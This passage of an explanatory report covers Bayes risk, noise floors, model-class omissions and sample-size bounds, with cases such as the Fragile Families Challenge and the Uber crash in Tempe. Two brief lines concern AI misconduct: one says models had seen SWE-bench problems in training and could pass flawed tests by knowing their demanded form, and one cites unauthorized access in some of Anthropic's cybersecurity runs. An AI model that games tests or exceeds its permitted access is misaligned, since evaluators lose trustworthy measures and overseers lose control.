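The obvious substitute for the true p is the share of people who answer 1 when several label each input. With few labels per input, this makes the error estimate too low on average. Suppose p = 0.5 and three annotators label the input independently. A quarter of the time all three agree, and the estimated error is 0. Otherwise they split two to one, and the estimated error is a third. The average estimate is 0.25, half the true value of 0.50. For an easier input with p = 0.9, the average estimate is 0.09, close to the true 0.10. The 2025 analysis proves that the bias depends on how well separated the two classes are, and that it can shrink much faster with more labels per input than earlier results suggested.

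Poor soft labels can also make the estimate far too high. If an annotator cautiously says "70%" in cases where the answer is really 95% certain, the estimate for those cases is 0.30 instead of 0.05. It helps to calibrate the soft labels, so that, for example, 70% of the cases labeled 0.7 turn out to be positive, but this isn't enough. If half of all labels are 1, an annotator who always says "50%" is perfectly calibrated, and their soft labels would put the Bayes risk at 0.50 even if the problem were easy. Calibrated soft labels can leave out information that the inputs contain, so in general they give another upper limit on the Bayes risk.

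Disagreement among annotators isn't the same as uncertainty about the outcome. Three radiologists can agree about a scan and all be wrong, or disagree about a scan that a better radiologist would find clear. Their disagreement measures the noise properly only if the system is meant to predict what a randomly chosen radiologist would say.

### A lower limit from nearest neighbours

In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart published a way to get a lower limit from ordinary labels. It uses the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar training example. With unlimited data, the neighbour is practically identical to the new case, so their two labels are like independent draws with the same p. The rule errs when the labels differ, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Cover and Hart showed that, for two classes, the limiting error N of this rule and the Bayes risk B satisfy

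B ≤ N ≤ 2B(1 − B)

Suppose N is 0.18. The Bayes risk is then at least 0.10, because 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18 and any lower Bayes risk would make the right-hand side smaller than N. It is at most 0.18, because the nearest-neighbour rule is itself a predictor.

Both ends of that range are possible. If every input has 10% noise, as in the digit example, the nearest-neighbour error is 0.18 and the Bayes risk is 0.10. (The best linear classifier in that example also has a risk of 0.18, but this is a coincidence.) If instead the labels of 36% of the inputs are coin flips and the rest are certain, the nearest-neighbour error and the Bayes risk are both 0.18. An assessor who knows only the nearest-neighbour error can't tell these two populations apart.

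The inequality also applies only to the limiting error. With a finite sample, the nearest neighbour may be unlike the new case, and the rule usually does worse than this limit. If its measured error is 0.255, the same calculation gives a supposed lower limit of 0.15, even if the true Bayes risk is 0.10, and so counts error caused by a shortage of data as noise. How quickly the measured error approaches its limit depends on how smoothly p changes from one input to the next, which nobody knows in advance. The same caution applies to estimating the noise floor from where an error curve seems to flatten, for instance by using the constant in a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data.

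### Why every estimate needs an assumption

*Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation* (Antos, Devroye and Györfi, 1999) proves that this difficulty is general. Without some condition on the population, no method of estimating the Bayes risk has a guaranteed rate of convergence, however slow. This holds even when the inputs are whole numbers.

No sample size is large enough to estimate the Bayes risk accurately for every population. Suppose there are a million equally common inputs and we collect a hundred examples. The chance that any input appears twice is about 1 in 200. In one population, every label is a fresh coin flip, so the Bayes risk is 0.50. In another, a single coin flip fixed each input's label permanently. A predictor that knew all the labels would never be wrong, so the Bayes risk is zero. Unless an input repeats, a hundred examples from one population look just like a hundred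 from the other. More examples would eventually distinguish these two populations, but for any sample size we can invent another pair with more inputs and the same problem.

Assumptions can rule out such cases. In *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error*, Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003) show that no estimate of the lowest possible squared error converges quickly for every population either. They then study two estimators under the assumption that the expected outcome changes at most in proportion to the distance between inputs. This assumption is plausible when the input is a patient's age, but much less plausible when it is computer code, where changing one character can break a program.

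The claim "no one could have predicted this" always depends partly on an assumption about the world. The assumption might be that similar cases have similar outcomes, or that the best doctors are close to the best possible predictor. Whoever uses the claim as an excuse should have to state and defend the assumption.

### Irreducible from these inputs

Devroye and colleagues treat the lowest possible error as a measure of how good a set of inputs is. The error is "irreducible" only given those inputs, though the word makes it sound like a fact about nature.

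The Bayes risk in the digit example drops from 0.10 to 0.05 if the predictor also has a sensor that detects half of the flipped labels and never gives a false alarm. The process that flips the labels hasn't changed, but the sensor goes off in 5% of cases, and a predictor that reverses its usual answer in those cases gets all of them right. It still gets the undetected flips wrong, which make up another 5% of cases.

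Anyone who could have installed the sensor could therefore have avoided half of the supposedly unavoidable error. Whether they were at fault for not installing it depends on whether they could have known about it and what it cost.

### Why life outcomes resist prediction

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes an unusually thorough test of how well a rich set of inputs can predict life outcomes. The data came from the Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study, formerly called the Fragile Families study, which has followed thousands of children born around 2000 in large American cities. In a competition called the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used data collected between birth and age nine to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's grit (perseverance),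 material hardship, eviction, a parent losing a job and a parent joining a training programme. The data contained about 13,000 variables on about 4,000 families. The organizers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams hadn't seen.

The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average of the training data. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) gives the best scores as 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. These last four scores are hard to compare, partly because the events differ in frequency. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 23% of parents in the training data joined a training programme, while 6% of families faced eviction. But nobody predicted any of the outcomes well,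 and the best models were only slightly better than a regression on four variables that an expert had picked.

Salganik and colleagues also found that the size of an error depended strongly on which family the teams were predicting and only weakly on which technique they used. The unexplained 81% of the variation in grades is only an upper limit on the Bayes risk, because it comes from the best predictor that anyone found. All the teams learned from the same training cases, so they may all have had too little data. Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin in an interview that he didn't know what would happen with a million times more families. Sara McLanahan, one of the organizers, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables. Luck and missing variables would both count towards the Bayes risk, but better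 inputs could remove only the error due to missing variables.

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues conducted 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the winning model's prediction. The main interviewer didn't know the predicted or actual grades. The researchers divide squared error into "irreducible error", which is the variation in outcomes among people whose recorded inputs are identical, and "learning error", which is the gap between the prediction and the average outcome for such people. Learning error therefore combines approximation, estimation and optimization error.

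They found three sources of irreducible error. Some important events happened after the last input, some facts were missing from the survey, and some answers were too coarse. The table shows four of the children, with grades on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Child | Predicted | Actual | What the inputs lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bella | 3.06 | 1.50 | Her father died after the age-nine survey, and her mother became depressed |
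| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He attended online school from the basement that term and often played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour, her grandparents and an aunt gave her family a great deal of help |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | "Not very close" was the most distant answer available for a very troubled relationship with her mother |

These persuasive stories don't show how much of the error comes from each source. A cause is easy to find after the event, and many children lose a parent without failing at school. Lundberg and colleagues report that the interviews didn't point to any small set of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

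Adding a lot more questions might not help either. A new input can't raise the Bayes risk, because a predictor can ignore it, but it can make learning harder. The trained model's error can therefore end up further above the Bayes risk even when the new input lowers that risk. Suppose an expert cut the survey's 12,942 variables to 1,000 and used a linear model in which only pairs of variables could interact. The model would still have 500,500 parameters to estimate from the 2,121 children in the training set for grades.

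The four children's cases differ considerably in where the fault lies. Nobody could have recorded the death of Bella's father in an earlier survey. But a school that made a new forecast every year might have taken it into account, so part of the problem is the choice to predict six years ahead. The survey's designers could have asked about Lola's relatives and neighbours, but that would have meant asking thousands of families more questions. Hennessey needed one more answer option, which is easy to add once somebody realizes it's missing.

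A much larger search of the same data produced similar results. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026), Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues predicted 484 outcomes at age 15 and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the model they selected did no better than guessing the average. The median improvement over a regression on a single variable was 0.01. They used standard methods and 2,121 families, so their results, like the Challenge's, don't give a lower limit on the noise.

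Cantrell and colleagues' most useful example here is height. The model selected by their elaborate search had an R² of 0.62. Sex alone gave 0.33, but a regression on just sex and the child's height percentile at age nine matched the selected model. They also cite a study by Sivak and colleagues, who predicted births and adoptions better with a small survey than with a large government registry, largely because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children. Less conventional inputs can also be useful. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports successful predictions from essays by people born in Britain in 1958.

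### Noise in the world and errors in the labels

The digit example doesn't specify what flips the labels. Suppose each pair of digits describes a patient, and the label records whether an illness came back. If the randomness is in the illness, a predictor that follows the correct rule is wrong about one patient in ten, and those patients may get the wrong treatment. But if the flips are a clerk's typing errors, the same predictor is right about every patient. The Bayes risk is 0.10 in both cases, so someone has to check the labels to find out which case it is.

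SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems that uses automated tests to decide whether an AI model's solution is correct. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The models' failures therefore partly reflected mistakes in the tests rather than the models' limits or a natural ceiling on the task.

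A flawed test, however, rejects the same correct solution every time, so its errors aren't random noise. A model can pass if it knows the particular form the test demands. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which could give them this knowledge. A near-perfect score on such a benchmark may therefore be achievable without being evidence of better programming.

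Consistent label errors can leave the Bayes risk at zero. Suppose the clerk always records the wrong label for the pair 11 and makes no other mistakes, and there is no randomness in the illness. The Bayes predictor for those records agrees with every label but is wrong about the 10% of patients with the pair 11. No estimate of the Bayes risk from the records would reveal these errors. The fault lies with whoever produced the labels or should have checked them, provided that checking was worthwhile.

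### What the noise floor excuses

Noise can make even the best possible prediction wrong. The forecast of 3.06 for Bella may have been the best anyone could have made from the data the survey had collected about her by age nine. If so, the people who trained the model did nothing wrong, even though the forecast was off by more than one and a half points.

It doesn't follow that the choice of inputs was reasonable, as the sensor example shows, or that anyone should have acted on the forecast. With a Bayes risk of 0.10, even the best engineering will leave about a hundred mistakes in a thousand decisions. Nobody can predict which decisions will be wrong, but the approximate number is predictable from the start. An operator who defends each mistake by proving that the noise floor is high also proves that a careful operator should have expected many such mistakes. The average may also understate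 the error rate for particular people, since the noise can be greater for some groups and inputs than for others.

Using a system with a high noise floor can still be reasonable, because a human caseworker with the same information would have the same floor. It depends on how much harm a mistake does and whether there is a better option, such as waiting for more information. Offering a child unneeded tutoring is a small mistake, but taking a child away from a safe family is a terrible one that would be hard to justify using a model with an R² of 0.19. Lundberg and colleagues advise decision-makers to focus less on accuracy and more on whether the decisions lead to better outcomes.

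The noise floor does not justify an unnecessarily complicated model either. Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin that the winning model for grades was basically impossible to understand and would be very difficult to check for unintended discrimination. A public agency that chose such a model over a four-variable regression would gain slightly in accuracy but lose its ability to find mistakes.

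## Testing whether the model class left out the truth

Suppose an assessor estimates the noise floor in the digit example at 0.10 and measures the system's error at 0.18. The remaining 0.08 might come from the model class, the data or the training run. Nobody can measure the class's share directly, because that would require knowing the best predictor in the class. An assessor can look for indirect signs of it by adding data, enlarging the class and studying the mistakes that are left, though other faults can produce the same signs.

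### Adding data

If a class leaves out the truth, more data should stop helping while the error is still above the noise floor. This reasoning relies on consistency, of which von Luxburg and Schölkopf distinguish two kinds. A procedure is consistent with respect to its class if its risk approaches that of the best predictor in the class as the sample grows. It is Bayes-consistent if its risk approaches the Bayes risk. If a procedure has only the first property, its error levels off above the noise floor, and the gap between them is the approximation error. A linear classifier trained to completion on a million digit pairs would almost certainly have a risk of 0.18, which is 0.08 above the noise floor.

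But some procedures aren't consistent even with respect to their own class. The risk of the nearest-neighbour rule described earlier also levels off at 0.18 when the Bayes risk is 0.10, because the rule copies noisy labels. Its class contains the best predictor, which always answers +1, since the rule would return that predictor if every training label were +1. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that taking a vote among several neighbours is Bayes-consistent for every population, provided the number of neighbours grows with the sample size, but more slowly. So two procedures whose risk levels off at the same value can need different repairs.

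An unfinished training run, an underestimated noise floor or extra data from the wrong population can also produce a plateau. A curve may look flat while it is still falling. If each tenfold increase in data lowers error by one percentage point, doubling the data lowers it by only 0.3 points, which is less than the sampling error of a test set of 10,000 cases.

### Enlarging the class

Another test is to train a richer model class on the same data. In the digit example, the designer can add the product of the two digits as a third input. A linear classifier with weights 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of 0.5 then gets totals of 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, so it follows the correct rule and the approximation error drops from 0.08 to zero.

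A richer class also removes the estimation error on the original ten examples, so the improvement is twice the approximation error.

The test can also miss a real omission. Suppose a different sample contains the four pairs in exactly the right proportions, but noise has flipped the label of the only example of 11. The rule "answer 1 unless both digits are 0" fits all ten labels, so it is the minimizer in both classes, with a risk of 0.18. The richer class seems to make no difference, even though the linear class left out the truth, because switching classes only moves the 0.08 from approximation error to estimation error.

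A larger neural network may also be easier to train, in which case part of the improvement comes from lower optimization error. The error can rise and then fall again as a network grows, a pattern known as double descent, so the result of comparing two sizes may depend on which two the assessor picked.

### Looking for a pattern in the mistakes

The pair 11 makes up a tenth of the population but accounts for half of the best linear classifier's mistakes. If every mistake came from the 10% noise, each pair's share of the mistakes would match its share of the population. On 11, the classifier disagrees with 90% of the labels. With two possible labels, the better answer is wrong at most half the time, so some of that error must be avoidable.

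However, the pattern doesn't show why the classifier went wrong. The classifier learned from the original ten examples disagrees with 90% of the labels on the pair 10, which other linear classifiers get right. A group with a 30% error rate may just be noisier than the rest. If the cases are divided into hundreds of groups, a few will look bad by chance.

A proof is better evidence than any of these tests. A few lines of algebra showed that no linear classifier can follow the digit rule. Nobody has such a proof for most real systems, but sometimes a record of the design shows what the system couldn't do.

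### The crash in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the American federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the death of a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo with Uber's experimental self-driving system hit her at 39 mph. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

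The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and sorted them into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". It then predicted each object's path from its previous positions and a goal that depended on its category. The goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, was normally to continue along that lane. Objects in the "other" category had no goal, so the system treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. Whenever the system changed an object's category, it ignored the object's previous positions.

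| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
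| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds it was too late for that, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the design allowed. In such cases the system delayed braking for one second, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. At 0.2 seconds, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

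The NTSB attributed the wrong predictions to a combination of three factors. The system never identified the woman as a pedestrian, it didn't use an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and it could not assign anyone the goal of jaywalking.

### Is this approximation error?

The missing goal looks like a textbook case of a model class that left out the truth. People had written the list of categories and goals by hand, so more footage of jaywalkers would not have added a new goal. That required a design change, which Uber made after the crash.

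Even with the goal missing, the system could predict from a pedestrian's observed movement that she would cross in the middle of a block, as long as it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. The error therefore also depended on the classifier, and the investigation doesn't settle why the classifier failed. It may have had too few examples of people pushing bicycles at night. The NTSB offers two explanations, that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers and that identifying objects is hard for any such system.

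If an assessor judges the path predictor alone, the error from the neglected positions counts towards its Bayes risk, because the positions weren't among its inputs. If the assessor judges the whole car, whose sensors had recorded the positions, the same error counts as approximation error. Someone who wants to call the error unavoidable can do so just by drawing the boundary around the predictor.

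Uber ran something close to a richer-class test when it tried its September 2018 software on the sensor data from the crash. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, which preceded the final report, the company said that the new version would have recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version combined the changes to path prediction with several others, and the result doesn't show which of them mattered, so a wider class is only one of several possible explanations for the improvement. A single crash also can't measure approximation error, which is an average over a population.

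I'd therefore use the Uber system to illustrate how a design can exclude the truth, but not how to measure approximation error.

### The case for blaming the designer

The person who chooses a model class could often have known what it left out. Uber's software made no allowance for jaywalkers, though its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, although another passage of the NTSB's account says "occasionally". Uber also trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorized dummies on a closed course.

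A workable alternative also existed, which matters in law because product liability cases often depend on whether a reasonable alternative design was available. Uber had made the changes by the time it resumed testing on public roads nine months later.

However, the NTSB doesn't assign fault, and it attributed the crash mainly to factors other than the model class. It determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted throughout the trip by her phone, which was streaming a television show. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective supervision of operators and its lack of precautions against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. The agency also listed the pedestrian's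 crossing while impaired by drugs and the state's weak oversight.

The agency concluded that Uber "did not adequately manage" the anticipated risk of its software's limitations. The agency expected an experimental system to have limitations, and how dangerous they were depended on the backups. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months earlier. It had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the self-driving system was on. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

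So the omission was foreseeable, but that alone doesn't put most of the fault on the designer. Leaving jaywalkers out of a prototype can be reasonable if everyone knows about it and the prototype stays on a closed course. Taking the same prototype onto city streets with fewer safeguards is a separate decision, and often a different person makes it.

### The no-free-lunch theorem as a defence

A designer might reply that every model class leaves something out. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved results in the 1990s that seem to support this reply. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) gives the usual statement: averaged over all possible binary classification problems, every learner gets exactly 50% of unseen inputs right. (The theorem of the same name mentioned earlier concerns how slowly a learner may approach the Bayes risk.)

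The noiseless digit example shows why. Suppose the training data contain the pairs 00, 01 and 10 with their correct labels, but no example of 11. Two rules fit these data, and one gives 0 for 11 while the other gives 1. Any answer a procedure gives for 11 is right under one rule and wrong under the other, so its accuracy on 11, averaged over the two rules, is 50%.

The theorem assumes that all possible truths carry equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since past examples then give no information about new ones. They see no good reason to accept the assumption. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* adds that real problems share a lot of structure, which suits the biases of neural networks.

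Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker claim that doesn't need the equal weighting. For any procedure that takes only data as input, there is some population on which it does badly and another procedure does well. In one textbook version, for any learner that has seen no more than half of the possible inputs, there is a population on which its expected risk is above one quarter, even though another learner would make no mistakes.

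This weaker claim is enough to show that leaving rules out of a model class isn't careless in itself. A linear classifier that fits the right answers for 00, 01 and 10 has to answer 1 on 11. That is a mistake if the rule is "the digits differ". But if the rule is "at least one digit is 1", the linear class gets 11 right without having seen it, while a class containing every rule gives no basis for choosing an answer. About 35% of samples of ten would contain no example of 11, so this advantage could easily matter.

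The theorem is a weak excuse for a particular omission, though. It shows that no model class can suit every conceivable world, but Uber's designers only needed one that suited streets where people sometimes cross outside crosswalks.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also point out that many standard procedures, such as empirical risk minimization, take both data and a model class as input. Empirical risk minimization is sensible relative to whatever class someone supplies, so that person should be able to give a reason for the class that fits the problem.

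*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) argues that scientists' preference for cross-validation, which compares methods on examples held out from training, must also correspond to a bias towards some truths over others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that cross-validation is justified relative to the candidates it compares. Even on their view, cross-validation can't reveal a good model class that nobody included.

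### Good reasons for a narrow class

The most common good reason to use a model class that leaves out the truth is a shortage of data. Barron's bound from the start of the report, C²/n + (nd/N) log N, is smallest when the number of nodes, n, equals C√(N/(d log N)). At that size, the approximation term is still as large as the estimation term. With a hundred times more data, the best network is only a little under ten times larger. These are bounds, and the actual errors may be smaller, but they show why a designer with limited data should not aim for zero approximation error.

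A designer may also want a model that people can check, such as the four-variable regression that nearly matched the best models in the Fragile Families Challenge. An agency that chooses the regression may be accepting some approximation error on purpose. It should still train the richer model at least once to learn roughly how much accuracy it is giving up.

Safety can also be a reason, though it needs checking. Uber limited its system's braking because false alarms might have caused violent manoeuvres. The NTSB accepted that a momentary delay could be technically reasonable, but it found that ruling out hard braking whenever a crash was unavoidable made testing more dangerous. Uber later removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash, so the original worry may have been justified at the higher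 speed.

### Do neural networks remove the problem?

Universal approximation theorems show that a neural network with a single hidden layer and enough nodes can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like. But anyone who trains a real system has to choose a fixed size for the network, so it can still have approximation error.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have a further limitation because they must handle inputs of varying length with a fixed number of layers. A standard test case is parity, or whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. For two digits, this is the rule in the digit example. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) describes a 2020 proof by Michael Hahn that covers simplified transformers in which each attention step picks out a single position. He proved that at a fixed depth, no setting of their weights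 computes parity for strings of every length. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that transformers trained on parity failed on longer strings in experiments, which fits Hahn's result.

The limit on what a transformer can compute depends on details such as numerical precision. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that fixed-depth transformers with fixed precision can compute no more than AC0 circuits, which have a fixed depth and consist of AND, OR and NOT gates. These circuits can't compute parity. If the precision grows with the length of the input, the limit rises to TC0 circuits, which also have gates for counting and can compute parity. Making the network wider, within reason, doesn't raise either limit.

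Other limits depend on unproven assumptions. *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (2026) cites a proof that no fixed-depth transformer can imitate every machine that reads symbols one at a time and updates an internal state, if inputs can be any length, unless TC0 equals NC1, a class that appears to be larger. Most complexity theorists doubt that the two are equal, but nobody has proved that they differ. Fixed-depth transformers can imitate these machines on inputs up to a set length.

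A model can get past the fixed-depth limits by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) reports that with T such steps, a transformer of fixed depth and precision can simulate any circuit of size T. The model class therefore depends on how much the system may write as well as on its architecture. A manager who caps the length of answers to save money has narrowed the class without touching the network. (The same survey lists multi-digit addition among the things that fixed-depth transformers can't do without these steps. That doesn't follow from the circuit limits, since AC0 circuits can add two numbers of any length.)

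These results are hard to turn into a figure for approximation error, because the proofs concern the worst case over inputs of unlimited length, whereas approximation error is an average over the inputs that people actually use. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) separates what an architecture can represent from what a finite model achieves, and argues that practical transformers operate far inside the theoretical boundary. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) says that relating the formal results to trained models is a central challenge for the field.

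A developer has little excuse for selling a fixed-depth model, with no room for intermediate steps, to check the parity of arbitrarily long records, because warnings about this have been in print since 2020. But these proofs don't explain why a large transformer would get the parity of a ten-digit string wrong. Some setting of its weights would almost certainly have given the right answer, so the assessor should look at the training data and training run instead.

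## Deciding whether too little data is an excuse

In the digit case, the collector stopped at ten examples and would naturally offer the defence "we didn't have enough data." To judge that defence, an assessor has to find out roughly how many examples would have been enough, how much error they would have removed and what they would have cost.

### How many examples are enough

Suppose a model class contains 2^20 predictors, about a million, and one of them is perfect. The training procedure returns any predictor that makes no mistakes on the training examples, so the danger is that a bad predictor survives by luck. Lecture slides from UBC, the University of British Columbia, put a limit on the chance of that. A predictor with a risk above ε gets one random example right with probability less than 1 − ε. It gets n independent examples right with probability less than (1 − ε)^n, which is at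 most e^(−εn). If the class contains |H| predictors, the chance that any bad one survives is less than |H|e^(−εn). To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With an error tolerance ε of 0.05 and a failure probability δ of 0.01, this comes to (13.86 + 4.61) / 0.05, or about 370 examples.

Most classes don't contain a perfect predictor, and random label noise rules one out. The procedure then has to compare numbers of mistakes, so the sample must be large enough to bring every predictor's training error within ε/2 of its true risk. The empirical risk minimizer can then look at most ε/2 better than it is, and the best-in-class predictor at most ε/2 worse, which keeps the estimation error below ε. A bound in lecture notes from UMass, the University of Massachusetts, gives the sample size for this:

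n ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε²

For the same class, tolerance and failure probability, that is 2 × 19.16 / 0.0025, or about 15,300 examples.

The requirement is forty times larger mainly because ε is now squared. A single mistake shows that a predictor isn't perfect, but it takes many examples to tell an error rate of 20% from one of 25%. Halving the tolerance to 0.025 raises the requirement from 370 to about 740 examples when one of the predictors is perfect, and from 15,300 to about 61,300 when none is. The size of the class matters much less. Doubling the number of predictors adds only 14 examples in the first case and 555 in the second.

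### What an assessor may demand

If the model class contains a perfect predictor, 370 examples are enough, so a team with 500 has more than it needs. Noisy labels can require many more examples, so an assessor who uses 370 as the threshold for a problem with noisy labels may excuse people who collected far too little data.

A sample of 15,300 examples is enough for any population, but a real population may need far fewer, so it is also a mistake to treat 15,300 as a minimum. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain that the theory makes no assumption about the population's probabilities, so its guarantees have to cover the worst case.

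In the digit example, there are 14 linear classifiers, so the general bound requires 6,350 examples to keep the estimation error below 0.05 with 99% probability. But the only classifier close to the best one is the one that errs on 10 instead of 11, and about 250 examples are enough to tell these two apart 99 times in 100. Someone who collected 300 examples would therefore have done the job properly, even though the bound requires about twenty times as many.

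For large networks, the bound is almost useless as a standard of care. The UMass notes point out that a model with d parameters, each stored as a 64-bit number, has at most 2^(64d) possible settings. With a million parameters and the same tolerance, the general bound works out to about 35 billion examples, but engineers routinely train networks of that size on far fewer.

So these bounds are more useful for defending a data collector than for accusing one. A collector who met the general bound has a good answer to the charge of gathering too little, provided that the examples were independent and came from the right population. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe drug discovery as a field where these conditions usually fail, because laboratory tests are so expensive that chemists label only a few compounds, which they select carefully beforehand. The guarantee doesn't cover a hand-picked sample,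 even if it is as large as the bound requires.

### Reading a learning curve

A learning curve plots a model's error against the number of training examples, so it measures what more data achieves on the actual problem. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, model such curves with the formula

error = a·n^(−b) + c

where a and b describe how fast the error falls and c is the level it approaches. The floor, c, includes the Bayes risk and any error that the method would still make with unlimited data.

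Suppose a model's error is 20% with 1,000 examples, 15% with 4,000 and 12.5% with 16,000. The second quadrupling of the data removed half as much error as the first. If this pattern continues, the error will approach 10%, and a shortage of data accounts for 2.5 of the current 12.5 percentage points.

The estimate of the floor is very sensitive to measurement error, though. If the last measurement had been 12.0%, the same reasoning would put the floor at 7.5%, and if it had been 13.0%, at about 11.7%. A half-point error is normal with a test set of 5,000 cases. Chen and colleagues warn that the floor is often hard to estimate because the falling part of the curve dominates at practical sample sizes.

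The slope near the point where collection stopped is easier to measure and more useful for a verdict. Suppose each label costs £2 and the system makes 10,000 decisions a year. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 examples would cost £6,000 and prevent 500 mistakes a year, or £12 per mistake prevented in the first year. Going from 16,000 to 64,000 would cost £96,000 and prevent 125 mistakes a year, or £768 each in the first year. That is far too much to pay to prevent a bad film recommendation, but very little to prevent a missed tumour.

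A team can draw most of this curve with the data it already has. If it has 16,000 examples, it can train on random subsets of 1,000 and 4,000 and see how quickly the error is falling. This makes it hard for the team to claim that it couldn't have known more data would help.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Test data can run short too, and then a dangerous system may have a spotless record. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. This is the rule of three: after n trials with no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. (It is the UBC calculation again, with one predictor and a failure probability of 0.05.)

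Three hundred clean trials therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. If the system makes a million decisions a year, that result is compatible with nearly 10,000 failures a year. A tester needs about 300,000 clean trials to support a claim of less than one failure in 100,000. Unauthorized access occurred in about one in 23,500 of Anthropic's cybersecurity runs, and ruling out a rate that high would take about 70,500 clean runs.

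The rule assumes that the trials are independent and represent the conditions of use. Running one test question 300 times gives little evidence about other questions, and testing in the wrong environment gives little evidence about the right one. A single failure in n trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n. If engineers then fix the fault and repeat the same 300 trials, passing them all is weaker evidence than passing 300 new ones, because the engineers have adapted the system to the old trials.

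An operator who lacks the resources to run 300,000 trials isn't necessarily at fault for running fewer, but shouldn't claim a failure rate that the trials can't support. The operator can often limit the damage in other ways, such as releasing the system slowly or having a person check its most dangerous actions.

### When one group has fewer examples

The same arithmetic applies to each group separately. If a test set of 10,000 patients includes only 100 from some minority, it can't rule out a failure rate of almost 3% for that minority, even if the system got all 100 right. The training data may be just as sparse for that group.

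Chen and colleagues propose a way to find out why a model makes more mistakes on one group than on another. They imagine training the same method on many random training sets and taking the majority answer for each input. Bias is the loss from the majority answer where it differs from the Bayes predictor's answer. Variance comes from individual trained models that disagree with the majority, and noise from the Bayes predictor's own errors. These aren't the same as approximation and estimation error, but they divide the error along similar lines. With suitable weights, the gap between groups 0 and 1 is

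gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

where N, B and V are each group's average noise, bias and variance. The weights matter because disagreement with the majority reduces error wherever the majority is wrong.

| Main source of the gap | What it suggests | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The model class suits one group better | Choose a more flexible class |
| Variance | One group has too few examples or more varied inputs | Collect more examples from that group |
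| Noise | The inputs predict the outcome less well for one group | Measure additional variables |

The differences can also cancel, since they can have opposite signs. Two groups may have equal error rates even though one has too little data and the other has noisier outcomes.

If the noise differs between two groups, no model can have equal expected error on both without extra information or some added bias or variance. Forcing the error rates to match may then simply worsen predictions for the group that had the more accurate ones. Chen and colleagues argue that this is hard to justify in medicine, and that developers should consider collecting data first.

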